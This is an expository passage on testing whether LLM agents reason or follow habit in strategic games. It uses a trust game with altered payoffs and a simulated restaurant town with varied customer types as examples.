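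It is more useful to ask which changes to a game an agent responds to, and at what point it stops responding, than to ask whether it recalls or reasons. Two agents may pass the same tests and still differ in an untested case, so it makes sense to test the cases that matter for a planned use and, where possible, to look inside the model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* shifted a model's internal estimate of its opponent and found that the estimate affected the model's choices only weakly, since they moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance.

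AI models have since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They couldn't have recalled proofs that nobody had written, so current models can clearly reason. Whether a particular experiment called on that ability depends on its design. An agent has little room to reason when it must answer with one letter, and it doesn't need to reason much when its first idea already gives an acceptable result.

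An agent's first idea can be acceptable in both the trust game and the restaurant town, but small changes to each could make it a bad choice. In the trust game, both players could start with $10 and the experimenter could halve the money sent instead of tripling it. A sender who gave $5 would then finish with at most $7.50, even if the receiver returned all $2.50 that arrived. The gift would also reduce the players' combined money and leave them with unequal amounts, however much the receiver returned. An agent that still sent $5 would almost certainly be following a habit.

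In the restaurant town, copying a popular dish and offering something different are both standard business advice, so neither shows that a manager reasoned its way to the choice. To test for this, researchers could give half of the towns customers who avoid dishes that both restaurants serve, and the other half customers who look for the cheapest version of a familiar dish. Managers would have to learn which customers they had from sales and comments alone. If they copied their rivals much more in the second kind of town, they would be responding to incentives and not just repeating advice.
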